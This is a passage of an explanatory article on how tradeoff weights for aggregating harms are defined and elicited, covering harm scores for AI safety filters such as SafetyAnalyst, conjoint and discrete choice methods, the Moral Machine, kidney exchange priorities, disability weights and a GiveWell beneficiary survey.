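# Eliciting Numerical Tradeoff Weights from Communities to Aggregate Harms

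## What a tradeoff weight is and how a harm score uses it

A tradeoff weight is a number that states how much one unit of a given harm or benefit counts in a total score. Organisations need these weights to compare outcomes of different kinds. A health agency, for example, may have to choose between relieving pain and extending lives, and an AI operator has to decide which requests its system may answer. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) describes the underlying judgment as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. Some designers of AI safety systems now propose to take these judgments from the communities the systems serve. Whether that is sound depends on how well anyone can measure the judgments.

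Suppose a thousand people ask an AI model for a plan for a five-day water fast, and all of them follow it. 800 people have a bad headache for a day, two are hospitalized with a disturbed heart rhythm, and 500 lose the weight they wanted to lose. Each outcome is an attribute, which is a feature on which the options (here, answering and refusing) differ. Suppose also that a day of headache has a weight of 1, a hospital stay has a weight of 400, and the wanted weight loss has a weight of −2, which is negative because benefits lower the total. The harm score is the sum of each outcome's count multiplied by its weight.

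| Outcome | Expected number | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of headache | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| Hospital stay | 2 | 400 | 800 |
| Wanted weight loss | 500 | −2 | −1,000 |
| Harm score | | | 600 |

The harm score is H = Σ wᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the expected amount of outcome i and wᵢ is its weight. Refusing scores zero, assuming that people who get no plan do not fast. A system that answers only when the answer's score is zero or less would therefore refuse.

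The ratio of two weights is how much of one harm is as bad as one unit of another. Economists call this exchange rate the marginal rate of substitution. Here one hospital stay is as bad as 400 days of headache. Someone who puts the rate at 50 gets a score of 800 + 100 − 1,000 = −100, and would want the system to answer. The two people agree on every fact about fasting and differ only on this ratio. The decision changes when the ratio crosses 100. Multiplying all three original weights by ten raises the score from 600 to 6,000 but doesn't change its sign, so only the ratios matter for the decision, and three outcomes require two ratios.

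### Units and ranges

If an analyst records headaches in thousands of people, the 800 headaches become 0.8, and the headache weight has to rise from 1 to 1,000 to keep the same judgment. If the analyst leaves it at 1, the total is 0.8 + 800 − 1,000 = −199.2, and the system hands out the plan. "Headaches count 1 and hospital stays count 400" is therefore incomplete without units. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states the general requirement that weights in a weighted sum must be proportional to the relative value of unit changes.

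The range of each attribute causes a subtler version of the same problem. Decision analysts often write the score in a normalised form, v(x) = Σ λᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) (Smith and Dyer, 2021, *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*). Each vᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of an attribute to 1 at the best, and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. Each weight is then the value of moving from the worst level of its attribute to the best, so it depends on how far apart those levels are.

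Suppose the options could cause anything from 0 to 1,000 headaches, 0 to 10 hospital stays and 0 to 1,000 wanted weight losses. At the exchange rates above, the full ranges are worth 1,000, 4,000 and 2,000 headaches, which gives weights of 0.14, 0.57 and 0.29. If the options could cause at most two hospital stays, that range is worth 800 headaches and the weights become 0.26, 0.21 and 0.53. Hospital stays go from the heaviest attribute to the lightest, even though the exchange rates haven't changed.

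UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, builds this gap between best and worst into the elicitation through "swing weighting". Fischer (1995) found that people who rate importance directly tend not to adjust for the gap. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) quotes Ralph Keeney, who called this neglect of range "the most common critical mistake". Saying that health matters more than money gives no exchange rate between them, and Baron observes that people easily say this without attending to how much health or how much money is involved.

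### Rankings, probabilities, severity labels and thresholds

Surveys and safety tools produce several other quantities that look like weights. A ranking is the least informative of them. Both people in the fasting example rank a hospital stay as worse than a headache, yet one would refuse the request and the other would answer it.

The filters that Google offers developers on its Gemini models illustrate the difference between how likely content is to be unsafe and how severe it is. Google's *Safety settings* says that the filter rates the probability that content is unsafe as high, medium, low or negligible, and that the developer chooses the probability level at which blocking begins for each category, regardless of severity. Google's example is that "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might think the slashing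 more severe. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a second set of filters that assigns each category separate scores for probability and severity.

Neither arrangement contains a tradeoff weight. A developer who moves the harassment setting from "block few" to "block most" changes how probable the harm must be before the filter acts, but does not state how much harassment a useful answer could justify. A severity label such as "major" ranks one harm above another, but there is no measure of how much worse it is until someone attaches a number to the label. A threshold is a cut-off applied to the finished score. Raising it from 0 to 700 in the fasting example would let the plan through without changing the exchange rate of 400.

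### SafetyAnalyst, a harm score with explicit weights

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a harm score of this kind for requests to language models. They wanted a safety filter whose decisions people could inspect and whose values a community could adjust without retraining the model.

The system first supposes that a model answers the request helpfully. It lists the stakeholders whom the answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. It then labels every effect by likelihood (low means under 30 percent, medium 30 to 70, high above 70), by extent (minor, significant, substantial or major) and by whether it is immediate or comes later. The result is called a harm-benefit tree. For a harmful prompt, the released system names 15 stakeholders on average, with about four harmful actions for each and three or four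 effects for each action, or roughly two hundred harmful effects in all. To build the system, the researchers had five large models write 18.5 million features of such trees for about 19,000 prompts, then trained two small open models to imitate them, one for harms and one for benefits.

A separate formula turns the tree into a score:

H = Σ(stakeholders) Σ(actions) Σ(effects) γ · W(action) · W(likelihood) · W(extent) · W(immediacy)

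Each effect contributes a product, and the score is the sum of the products. The factor γ holds the discounts for later effects and for benefits, and benefits enter with a minus sign. A score above zero means "unsafe". The formula has 28 adjustable parameters:

- 16 weights for categories of harmful action, such as child harm, defamation, deception and privacy;
- 2 ratios between the likelihood levels of harms, and 3 between their extents;
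- 5 ratios for the likelihood and extent of benefits;
- 2 discounts, one for later effects and one for benefits.

None of the 28 parameters represents the kind of effect or the number of people affected. A death and a lost wage count the same if they follow from the same category of action and carry the same labels. "Businesses" counts as a single stakeholder however many there are, except that the extent label reflects how widespread the harm is. Li and colleagues suggest that a deployment for companies could raise the weight for financial property loss, but no such weight exists because financial property loss is a kind of effect.

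To set the parameters, the researchers took 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset. They searched for values between 0 and 1 whose scores best reproduced the labels. On 300 further prompts the fitted system reached an F1 score of 88.8 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the system flags.)

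The fitted weights are odd as a statement of values. Defamation got the highest weight, followed by child harm, self-harm, political usage and criminal activities. Low-likelihood effects and minor harms got weights near zero, while the three levels of extent above minor all got the same weight. A benefit counted 7.59 percent as much as a harm.

If a tree held only the three outcomes of the fasting example, these weights would effectively remove both harms from the score, the hospital stay because it is unlikely and the headache because it is minor, and leave only the benefit. An expected-harm calculation discounts an unlikely catastrophe in proportion to its probability. SafetyAnalyst instead puts a one-in-four chance and a one-in-a-million chance in the same "low" band, and the fitted weight for that band is close to zero.

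Li and colleagues score one prompt in detail, a request to explain how phishing scams work. The largest harm in its tree, high-likelihood social damage to people at risk of phishing, contributes 0.21 to the score. Two financial losses of medium likelihood contribute 0.07 each, which implies that medium likelihood counts a third as much as high. The three largest benefits contribute −0.13 each. With all the smaller entries included, the score is −0.05, just on the safe side. All three listed harms fall under deception, so raising the deception weight by about 15 percent would flip the verdict. The benefits do not fit the published discount, however. If a benefit counts 7.59 percent as much as a harm, none should exceed 0.076 in size, so it is unclear exactly what the percentage measures.

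On six public sets of test prompts, SafetyAnalyst averaged 81.2, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, the best competing safety filter, and 81.6 for GPT-4. Li and colleagues weighted each set by its number of prompts, and more than half of the prompts come from one set, SORRY-Bench. WildGuard scored higher on four of the six sets, and if every set counts equally, its average is slightly higher, at 87.0 to 86.6. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists newer open filters that average 90.9 and 92.1 on seven sets of prompts, though only some of these sets were also used to test SafetyAnalyst. SafetyAnalyst's visible weights are therefore a stronger reason to use it than its accuracy.

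### Why the fitted weights are not anyone's exchange rates

Nobody judged defamation to be worse than child harm, though the fitted numbers are easily read that way. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) explain in *WildTeaming at Scale* that they made WildJailbreak by instructing GPT-4 to write prompts that would break the rules in each of 13 risk categories, along with safe prompts to go with them. A label therefore largely records which instruction GPT-4 had received. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights reflect the values of whichever annotators or language models supplied the labels.

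Human labels would not have solved the problem either, because labeling prompts "harmful" or "benign" doesn't show how much worse one harmful prompt is than another. The weights also depend on the size of the trees. Suppose prompts about one topic produce forty harmful effects each and prompts about another produce four, and both need a total of 2 to outweigh the benefits. The first topic needs a weight of only 0.05 per effect, while the second needs 0.5. The fit would return a tenfold difference that doesn't reflect which topic is worse. It is not known whether this is why defamation ranked above child harm, but the method has no safeguard against this distortion.

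Tests by Li and colleagues suggest that the labels barely constrain some of the weights. On the plain prompts of one test set, randomly shuffling the likelihoods across all the trees cut accuracy (F1) from 90.9 to 82.0, while shuffling the categories of harmful action cut it only to 88.6, and shuffling the benefits only to 89.9. Very different orderings of the 16 action categories would therefore fit the labels almost as well, though a community would probably care most about the weights on these categories. Li and colleagues interpret the low weight on benefits as a sign that the labels may have underrepresented the value of being helpful.

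*SafetyAnalyst* left validation on diverse human populations to future work. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) began that work in *PluriHarms*, where 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Child harm, self-harm and criminal activity were among the features that raised the ratings. The researchers then refitted SafetyAnalyst's weights on 100 of the prompts and predicted the ratings of the other 50. On a scale from 0 to 1, weights fitted to the average rating gave an error of 0.361, hardly better than the 0.386 from random guessing. Weights fitted to each person separately gave an error of 0.311. GPT-4.1, given examples of a person's earlier ratings and no explicit weights, had an error of 0.196.

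Some of that error probably comes from the trees. When Li, Pyatkin and colleagues asked paid annotators about the released system's output, the annotators rated its harmful effects as plausible only 54 percent of the time. The system also failed to list any physical harm to infants from a post urging parents to feed them honey, and changing the weights cannot account for an effect that is missing from the tree.

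### What adding up assumes

Any score of this form requires that people can compare the harms. Li and colleagues list incommensurability, the possibility that some values share no common scale, as an unsolved issue for their system. They also warn that summing harms and benefits will ultimately not be enough for safe decisions.

Adding harms also requires that they do not interact. Smith and Dyer distinguish two conditions. Mutual preferential independence holds when the tradeoff between some attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. With three or more attributes, an additive function can rank the options correctly if and only if this condition holds. But the usual ways of eliciting the parts of that function also require difference independence, which means an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others.

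Their example is a person who values a life at its quality multiplied by the square root of its length (and by a term for spending, held fixed here). This person's preferences meet the first condition but fail the second, because better health is worth more to someone who will live longer. Suppose an analyst misses this and builds an additive score that gives equal weight to quality, ranging from 0.2 to 1, and length, ranging from 0 to 50 years. Zero years in perfect health then scores 0.5, the same as fifty years at the lowest quality, although this person places no value on zero years at any quality. An additive function that uses logarithms would get the ranking right, but the analyst will not find it if the person answers the standard questions in the natural way.

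Such interactions are easy to find among AI harms. An answer that reveals someone's home address does some damage, and so does one that reveals when they are out. An answer that reveals both may do far more damage than the two separate answers combined. SafetyAnalyst multiplies likelihood by extent within each effect, but it only adds the effects together.

An additive score also lets enough of any benefit compensate for any harm. If a benefit counts 7.59 percent as much as a harm, fourteen benefits with the highest labels outweigh one harm of full weight, whatever the harm is. Many people would accept this for headaches but not for the abuse of a child, and some will refuse to name a rate at all.

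To supply the weights for the fasting example, a community has to say how many days of headache are as bad as one hospital stay, and how many days of headache one person's wanted weight loss offsets. It also has to accept that these rates stay the same however many hospital stays there are and whatever other harms accompany them. SafetyAnalyst's 16 categories of harmful action require 15 exchange rates even before accounting for likelihood, extent or benefits, and hardly anyone has had reason to consider how many acts of defamation are as bad as one act of child harm. Researchers can ask people these questions directly, or they can ask people to choose between whole cases and infer the weights from their choices.

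## Estimating weights from choices with conjoint and discrete choice methods

People who cannot put a number on a tradeoff can often still choose between two cases. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should receive a donor kidney. Many said that giving each feature of a patient a weight and adding up the weights came closest to how they decided, but when asked about the weights, they could say only which features counted for more. In conjoint analysis and discrete choice experiments, respondents only make choices, and the analyst estimates the weights that would explain those choices.

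### From choices to coefficients

The researcher lists the attributes that matter and chooses a few levels for each. A survey about an AI assistant might vary the number of users whose private data the assistant leaks and the number of useful questions it refuses to answer. A computer builds two options from randomly drawn levels, the respondent picks one, and the process repeats with new draws. Because the levels are random, options with and without a leak are alike on average in everything else, so any difference in how often respondents pick them comes from the leak, apart from sampling error.

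Respondents usually make about five such choices each, according to *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026). Some recent surveys about AI ask for more. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) used six attributes and eight choices per person. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 people each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. They evaluated 256,302 proposals but made only 128,151 choices. The number of choices better indicates how much information the survey provides, because choosing one proposal in a pair also means rejecting the other.

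A discrete choice experiment adds a model of how people choose. Each option has a utility, which is the weighted sum of its attributes plus a random term for whatever varies from one moment to the next, and the respondent picks the option with the higher utility. If the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is the logit model:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ βₖ(aₖ − bₖ)

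P(A) is the probability of choosing option A, aₖ and bₖ are the amounts of attribute k in options A and B, and βₖ is the coefficient of that attribute. The left side is the log-odds of choosing A over B. Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, point out that other common distributions give nearly the same results. The assumption that the attributes' effects add together matters more.

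Suppose that when two options differ only by one privacy breach, 69 percent of respondents pick the option without the breach. The natural logarithm of 69/31 is 0.8, so a breach has a coefficient of −0.8. When the options differ only by one refused answer, 55 percent avoid the refusal, which gives a coefficient of −0.2. The exchange rate is −0.8 / −0.2 = 4, so one privacy breach is as bad as four refused answers. In a real survey, most pairs differ in several ways at once, and software finds the coefficients that make the whole set of choices most probable.

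### Why only the ratios mean anything

Suppose another group answers the same survey less carefully, and both coefficients are half as large, at −0.4 and −0.1. The table shows how often each group would choose an option with one privacy breach over an option with a given number of refused answers.

| Refused answers in the other option | Choose the breach, coefficients −0.8 and −0.2 | Choose the breach, coefficients −0.4 and −0.1 |
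|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 43% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 69% | 60% |
| 20 | 96% | 83% |

The second group's answers are closer to an even split in every row but one. Both groups split evenly at four refused answers, so the exchange rate is the same for both.

An option's utility is Σ wₖxₖ + σε, where the w's are the true weights, ε is a random term of standard size and σ is the size of the randomness in the group's choices. Multiplying every weight and σ by the same number changes no choice, so the analyst can estimate only the coefficient βₖ = wₖ/σ. If the coefficient on privacy breaches is −0.8 in one community and −0.4 in another, the second community may mind breaches half as much, or its members may have answered twice as erratically. The coefficients alone don't distinguish these explanations, but dividing one coefficient by another cancels σ, so the communities' exchange rates between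 harms are still comparable. These ratios are enough to build a harm score, because if a breach's coefficient is four times a refused answer's, the analyst can give the refused answer a weight of 1 and the breach a weight of 4.

Noise still makes the ratio harder to estimate precisely. If the margin of error on the refusal coefficient is ±0.06 and the breach coefficient is known exactly, the careful group's exchange rate lies between 3.1 and 5.7. With the halved coefficients and the same margin, it lies between 2.5 and 10. A rate whose denominator is close to zero can take almost any value. The cancelling also depends on the noise being the same size for every attribute. Responses are noisy. Clayton and colleagues found that respondents who faced an identical choice twice within minutes picked the same option only about 75 percent of the time.

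A survey on income tax shows the same arithmetic with real data. Its 2,000 American respondents each chose between eight pairs of tax plans. When Acharya and colleagues reanalysed the choices, a one-point rise in the tax rate on incomes under $10,000 lowered the log-odds of support for a plan by 0.043, and a one-point rise on incomes over $375,000 raised them by 0.011. On average, it takes about four extra points at the top to make up for one extra point at the bottom. Respondents also stated their ideal rate for the top bracket separately, and their answers correlated at 0.37 with the model's coefficients for them. This correlation supports the model's rough ordering of people by how keen they are to tax the rich, but it is little evidence of whether the four-to-one ratio is right.

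### The average marginal component effect

Many conjoint studies, especially in political science, report the average marginal component effect (AMCE) instead of exchange rates. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced this measure. The AMCE of a privacy breach is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when a breach is added to it. The average is taken over the option's other attributes, the attributes of the competing option, and the respondents (Imai, *Conjoint Controversy*, 2020). Because the attributes are drawn at random, an analyst can estimate the AMCE by comparing how often people choose options with and without the breach, without assuming how people combine attributes. This is an advantage over the logit model, but the AMCE isn't a tradeoff weight.

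One reason is that an attribute's AMCE depends on the other attributes in the survey. With the earlier breach coefficient of −0.8, a breach lowers an option's chances by 19 percentage points if the options differ in no other way. Suppose the researcher adds a second attribute, death, with a coefficient of −4, and gives each option an even chance of involving a death. Exactly one option then involves a death in half of the pairs. In those pairs, the death decides nearly every choice, and a breach shifts the probability by less than 2 points. Over all pairs, the AMCE of a breach falls from 19 points to about 10, even though nobody's view of privacy has changed.

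Comparing harms by how much they change choice probabilities also understates the severe ones, and the worse the harm, the larger the error, because no harm can lower an option's share by more than 50 points from an even split. When two options differ only by a refused answer, the worse one still gets 45 percent of the choices, 5 points below an even split. When they differ only by a death, the worse one gets 2 percent, 48 points below. Dividing 48 by 5 makes a death about ten times as bad as a refusal, while the coefficients make it twenty times as bad. The harms that matter most to a safety policy are seldom small changes, but for very small changes from the same starting point the problem disappears, because the factor that converts utility into probability is the same for both attributes and cancels. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*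 (2026) proves this for a model of this family.

The AMCE also combines the number of people who prefer an option with the strength of their preference. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that it can point the opposite way from the majority's preference. For example, a community of five people might be choosing whether a health assistant answers or refuses questions about drug doses, and whether it deletes or keeps conversations.

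| Rank | Members 1 to 3 | Members 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Answers, deletes | Refuses, deletes |
| Second | Refuses, deletes | Refuses, keeps |
| Third | Answers, keeps | Answers, deletes |
| Worst | Refuses, keeps | Answers, keeps |

Three of the five members want the assistant to answer dose questions, whichever way it treats conversations. If each setting is paired with each of the other three and all five members vote on every pair, the two settings that answer win 11 and 3 of their 15 votes, or 47 percent on average. The two that refuse win 12 and 4, or 53 percent. The AMCE of answering is therefore about −7 points, and a reader who took it as the majority's preference would have the assistant refuse. The AMCE is negative because members 1 to 3 would give up answers to get deletion, while members 4 and 5 care most about refusal. In an example by Abramson and colleagues with five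 voters and four candidates, a majority prefers men to women within each party, yet the AMCE of being a man is −1/15, the same as the AMCE of answering in the health assistant example.

Real surveys contain milder versions of this pattern. In one study of 1,191 respondents choosing between political candidates, the average effect of a candidate's sex was close to zero. Acharya and colleagues estimated separate coefficients for different kinds of respondents and found that 83 percent leaned toward women, most of them only slightly. The average effect of describing a candidate as empathetic was also close to zero, but respondents split 49 to 51, with Democrats mostly in favour and Republicans mostly against. The method predicts each person's coefficients from characteristics such as party, age and education, so a respondent who "leans toward women" is someone whose characteristics go with that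 preference on average. It therefore misses disagreement among people who share the same characteristics.

Imai observes that the two sides of the debate agree on what the AMCE measures and disagree only on whether it is the right quantity for studying elections. It may well be the right quantity for predicting vote shares. But a harm score needs exchange rates, and Acharya and colleagues, one of whom helped introduce the AMCE, say plainly that it cannot provide them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* includes the same warning about its own results.

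Exchange rates provide information that the AMCE does not. In another candidate survey that Acharya and colleagues reanalysed, prosecuting journalists lowered voters' preference for a candidate 0.93 times as much as belonging to their party raised it. The rate was 1.05 among liberals and 0.70 among conservatives. A rate above 1 means that party loyalty no longer makes up for the prosecutions, so the rate shows which voters would desert their party's candidate. Estimating such rates for individuals takes far more data than estimating an AMCE. *Estimands*, a chapter of the guide to software for this method, sets the minimum at 5,000 respondents who each make at least ten choices. Their recorded characteristics must also explain more than half of the variation in their preferences.

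### The Moral Machine

The best-known conjoint study of moral tradeoffs, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), reports average marginal component effects (AMCEs). In its online game, a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups, and the player decides whether it stays on course or swerves. The game varied nine attributes: whether the potential victims were humans or pets, their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether sparing them required the car to swerve. Players in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million decisions.

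Players' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. They also favoured people of high status and people who crossed legally, but only weakly preferred letting the car stay on course.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players each by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consisted largely of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. In the Southern cluster, the preference for humans over pets was weaker, while the preferences for women and for fit people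 were stronger. A developer who applied one cluster's weights in another would therefore misjudge some tradeoffs. The players were volunteers, disproportionately young, college-educated men, so they do not represent the public even within a single country.

The 49 points for age do not measure how many old people a player would sacrifice for one young person, and the game was poorly suited to finding out. In 12 of the 13 dilemmas in each session, the groups differed on a single trait, such as age or number, apart from where they stood and what the car had to do, so players seldom had to weigh youth against numbers directly. Players also could not ask the car to ignore personal traits. Other researchers, whom Keswani and colleagues cite, later trained models on the same data to predict moral judgments. A model can produce an exchange rate between age and numbers, but that rate depends mainly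 on the assumption that answers to separate dilemmas share one scale.

### Setting priorities in a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, estimated the public's priorities and built them into a working algorithm. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several sets tie. Freedman and colleagues asked members of the public to choose between patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. Each attribute had two levels, which made eight patient profiles. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a relative of the logit model, which gives each profile a score s. The probability of choosing profile i over profile j is sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). When sets of swaps tie for the most transplants,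 the algorithm picks the one with the highest total score.

The public's answers therefore only break ties. However strongly respondents favour young patients, the algorithm never reduces the number of transplants to prioritise them. The researchers, not the public, chose this rule, and it limits the harm that mistaken scores can do.

Adding Bradley-Terry scores can make the result depend on how consistently respondents answered. Each score is the exponential of a utility, so response noise, which cancels out of a ratio of coefficients, does not cancel out of a sum of scores. Suppose one set of swaps serves two patients with scores of 1 and 0.01, and another serves two patients with scores of 0.4 each. The first set wins by 1.01 to 0.80. If respondents had held the same views but answered more erratically, so that all the coefficients were half as large, each score would become its own square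 root and the second set would win by 1.26 to 1.10. An algorithm that adds scores should use the utilities computed from the coefficients, without exponentiating them, if its choices are to reflect what people value and not how carefully they filled in the survey.

### People who decide by thresholds and rankings

Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg, who worked on the kidney-exchange algorithm, also helped run the 20 interviews about donor kidneys. The interviews cast doubt on the additive model behind this kind of work. Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature as more than a simple quantity. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because they thought the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Others gave weight to time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers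 had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. For some, the importance of one feature depended on another; for example, dependents mattered only if they were young.

Analysts can model thresholds by giving every level its own coefficient, so that a first dependent can add weight even if a second adds none. They can also add interaction terms for pairs of attributes, but the number of pairs grows quickly. The 16 categories of harmful action in SafetyAnalyst would need 120 such terms. Thresholds also differ from person to person, so Keswani and colleagues call for individual models, which need many more choices from each person.

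Rankings of attributes are harder to accommodate in an additive model. One interviewee looked first at the years of life a patient would gain and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within two years. This person would choose a patient with one dependent over a patient with none, even if the first would gain up to two fewer years, so an additive model would value each dependent at two years. The model would then value five dependents at ten years, although this person would still give up no more than two. Acharya and colleagues accept that such rules do not fit their framework. In a harm score, the resulting error grows with the number of people harmed.

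The usual check may not reveal the problem either. Acharya and colleagues compare the average effects that their model implies with AMCEs calculated directly from the data, and in their applications the two are nearly identical. But fitting a logit model already pulls its average predictions for each attribute toward the observed choices, so close agreement is weak evidence that people add up the attributes when they choose. Predicting choices between unusual combinations, such as many dependents against a few years of life, would be a harder test.

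Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these rules are in a population, and people may not accurately explain how they made their choices. Four of the 20 changed their minds about something as they talked, and six expressed doubts about their own judgments. Still, the interviews give reason to distrust an additive model outside the range of cases that respondents saw.

### Whether hypothetical choices match real ones

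The choices described so far had no consequences, but in *Eliciting Preferences over Life and Death*, Sullivan (2020) designed an experiment in which a cat's life depended on the answers. He recruited 311 people online and told them that one of them, chosen at random, would decide which of two cats with kidney failure received $12,000 toward a transplant. The other cat was unlikely to get a transplant.

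Participants worked through tables in which one patient's survival times stayed fixed while the other patient's survival after a transplant rose from row to row. They marked the row at which they would switch the transplant to the other patient. They also ranked five general rules, such as saving whoever would die first or extending life by the most months. Everyone first answered hypothetical questions about cats and about humans, then answered the cat questions again with the real transplant at stake.

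With the transplant at stake, 46 percent of people ranked the rules differently, 25 percent chose a different favourite, and 83 percent moved their switching point in at least one of the four tables. But the group's overall ranking of the rules stayed the same, and so did its average balance between saving more months of life and sharing them equally.

Sullivan concludes that hypothetical answers may be reliable in the aggregate and noisy for individuals. If so, they could still be used to estimate a community's weights. The claim about individual noise is less secure, because nobody answered the same question twice under the same conditions. Some of the 46 percent would probably have changed their rankings anyway, and the design cannot separate them from people who thought harder because the cat was real. Each participant also had only a 1 in 311 chance of deciding anything. Sullivan found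 that the answers with real stakes predicted how people divided money between strangers, while the hypothetical answers added nothing significant. However, the two estimates, 0.23 and 0.14, each have a standard error of about 0.09, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also bears on the additive model. Sullivan summarised each person's choices with the formula u = (x^ρ + y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where x and y are the two patients' survival times. When ρ is 1, a month counts the same whichever patient lives it, as a harm score with one fixed weight per month would require. Only 18 percent of the people whose answers fitted the formula had a ρ near 1. The average ρ with real stakes was −0.29, which makes an extra month for a patient with six months to live worth about six times as much as an extra month for a patient with 24. However, 64 percent of the people whose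 answers fitted the formula leaned toward saving more months in total, and 36 percent leaned toward equality.

Simple rules described people's choices no better. Only 27 percent of participants followed any one rule through all four tables, and 36 percent never gave an answer that matched a rule. The test was strict because each rule allowed only one switching point per table. Even so, most of these people had an exchange rate that changed with the survival times they were shown.

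## Asking for exchange rates directly, and people who refuse to trade

An analyst who infers exchange rates from choices has to assume something about how people choose. The analyst can instead ask for the rate directly, or keep increasing what respondents must sacrifice to keep one outcome until they give it up. These questions need less modelling, but the answers depend heavily on what the question holds fixed, and some people don't give a rate.

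### Three direct questions

In a willingness-to-pay study, the interviewer describes a fixed reduction in risk and asks for the most the respondent would pay for it. The example might be a medicine that lowers the respondent's own risk of dying by 5 in 1,000 over ten years. Economists divide the payment by the risk reduction to get the "value of a statistical life". An answer of $200 gives $200 / 0.005 = $40,000, because 1,000 people who gave that answer would together pay $200,000 and expect five fewer deaths. Respondents weigh their own money against their own risk, so poor people give low answers even if they value their lives as much as anyone does.

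The person trade-off asks respondents to compare harms without using money. It specifies two harms and how many people suffer the first, and respondents say how many people would have to suffer the second for the two groups to be equally badly off. Someone who says that 400 people with a day of headache are as badly off as one person in hospital has directly stated the exchange rate from the fasting example. The answer also depends on the respondent's view of fairness, because someone who would rather spread harm thinly over many people will give a higher number than someone who cares only about the total.

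In a programme choice, respondents decide on behalf of their community. One question from a survey in Ghana and Kenya asks them to choose between a programme that saves six young children and gives $1,000 each to five families, and one that saves five children and gives $1,000 each to ten families. Anyone who picks the second gives up one life for five more transfers, or $5,000. If they pick the first, the interviewer raises the number of transfers until they switch, and the switching point brackets their exchange rate. Respondents need no money of their own and no grasp of small probabilities. Policymakers who use a harm score are also deciding for other people, so this question comes closest to the one they face when setting safety policy. But Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, point out that every new policy decision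 would need its own experiment, whereas analysts can reuse a value of statistical life.

### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the health lost to different conditions around the world, uses the best-known official set of harm weights. Its disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for death, so five years with a condition weighted 0.2 count as one lost year of healthy life. In the 1990s, panels of health professionals set these weights by person trade-off.

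Salomon and colleagues (2012), in *Common Values in Assessing Health Outcomes from Disease and Injury*, asked the public instead. About 13,900 people answered surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,300 answered online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which was healthier. The researchers used these choices to order 220 health states. To place the states between full health and death, they asked some online respondents to compare programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that prevent illness. Acute schizophrenia got the highest weight, 0.76, while mild anaemia got less than 0.01.

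Some weights changed a great deal. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2020) gives the 2008 weight for blindness as 0.6, and in the new set it was 0.195. The public did not necessarily disagree with the experts, because the question had also changed, and a blind person can be healthy and still have lost a great deal. Wording also mattered. A 2015 revision, whose weights later rounds of the study kept using, added respondents from four European countries and described complete hearing loss differently, and the weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215.

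### The survey in Ghana and Kenya

Disability weights cover only health. GiveWell also has to compare health with income, because it recommends charities by the good they do per dollar, and some prevent malaria while others give people cash. Its "moral weights" are tradeoff weights on a scale where doubling one person's consumption for one year counts as 1. Until 2019 they came from its staff, whose median weights were 48 for averting the death of a child under five and 85 for averting the death of anyone older. The staff knew little about the lives of the people the charities served, so GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask people in similar circumstances.

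GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* reports that IDinsight first ran four pilots in Kwale County, Kenya, and found that answers were highly sensitive to how it framed the questions. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Preferences* (2018) lists the median value of a child's life under each method. It was $204 when parents said what they would pay for a drug to save their own child from certain death, $15,000 in the programme choice, and $10 million in an earlier question about giving to others. Parents who named small sums often said they would pay anything they could, so the $204 measures what they could afford.

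IDinsight conducted the full survey between May and September 2019, interviewing 1,820 poor people. Their average consumption was roughly $300 a year, and 44 percent could read and write. Interviewers taught probability using examples of lotteries and dangerous roads, along with pictures of 1,000 people. They then described a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years and a medicine that would cut this to 15, which respondents could pay for in small instalments. The same people also made the programme choices.

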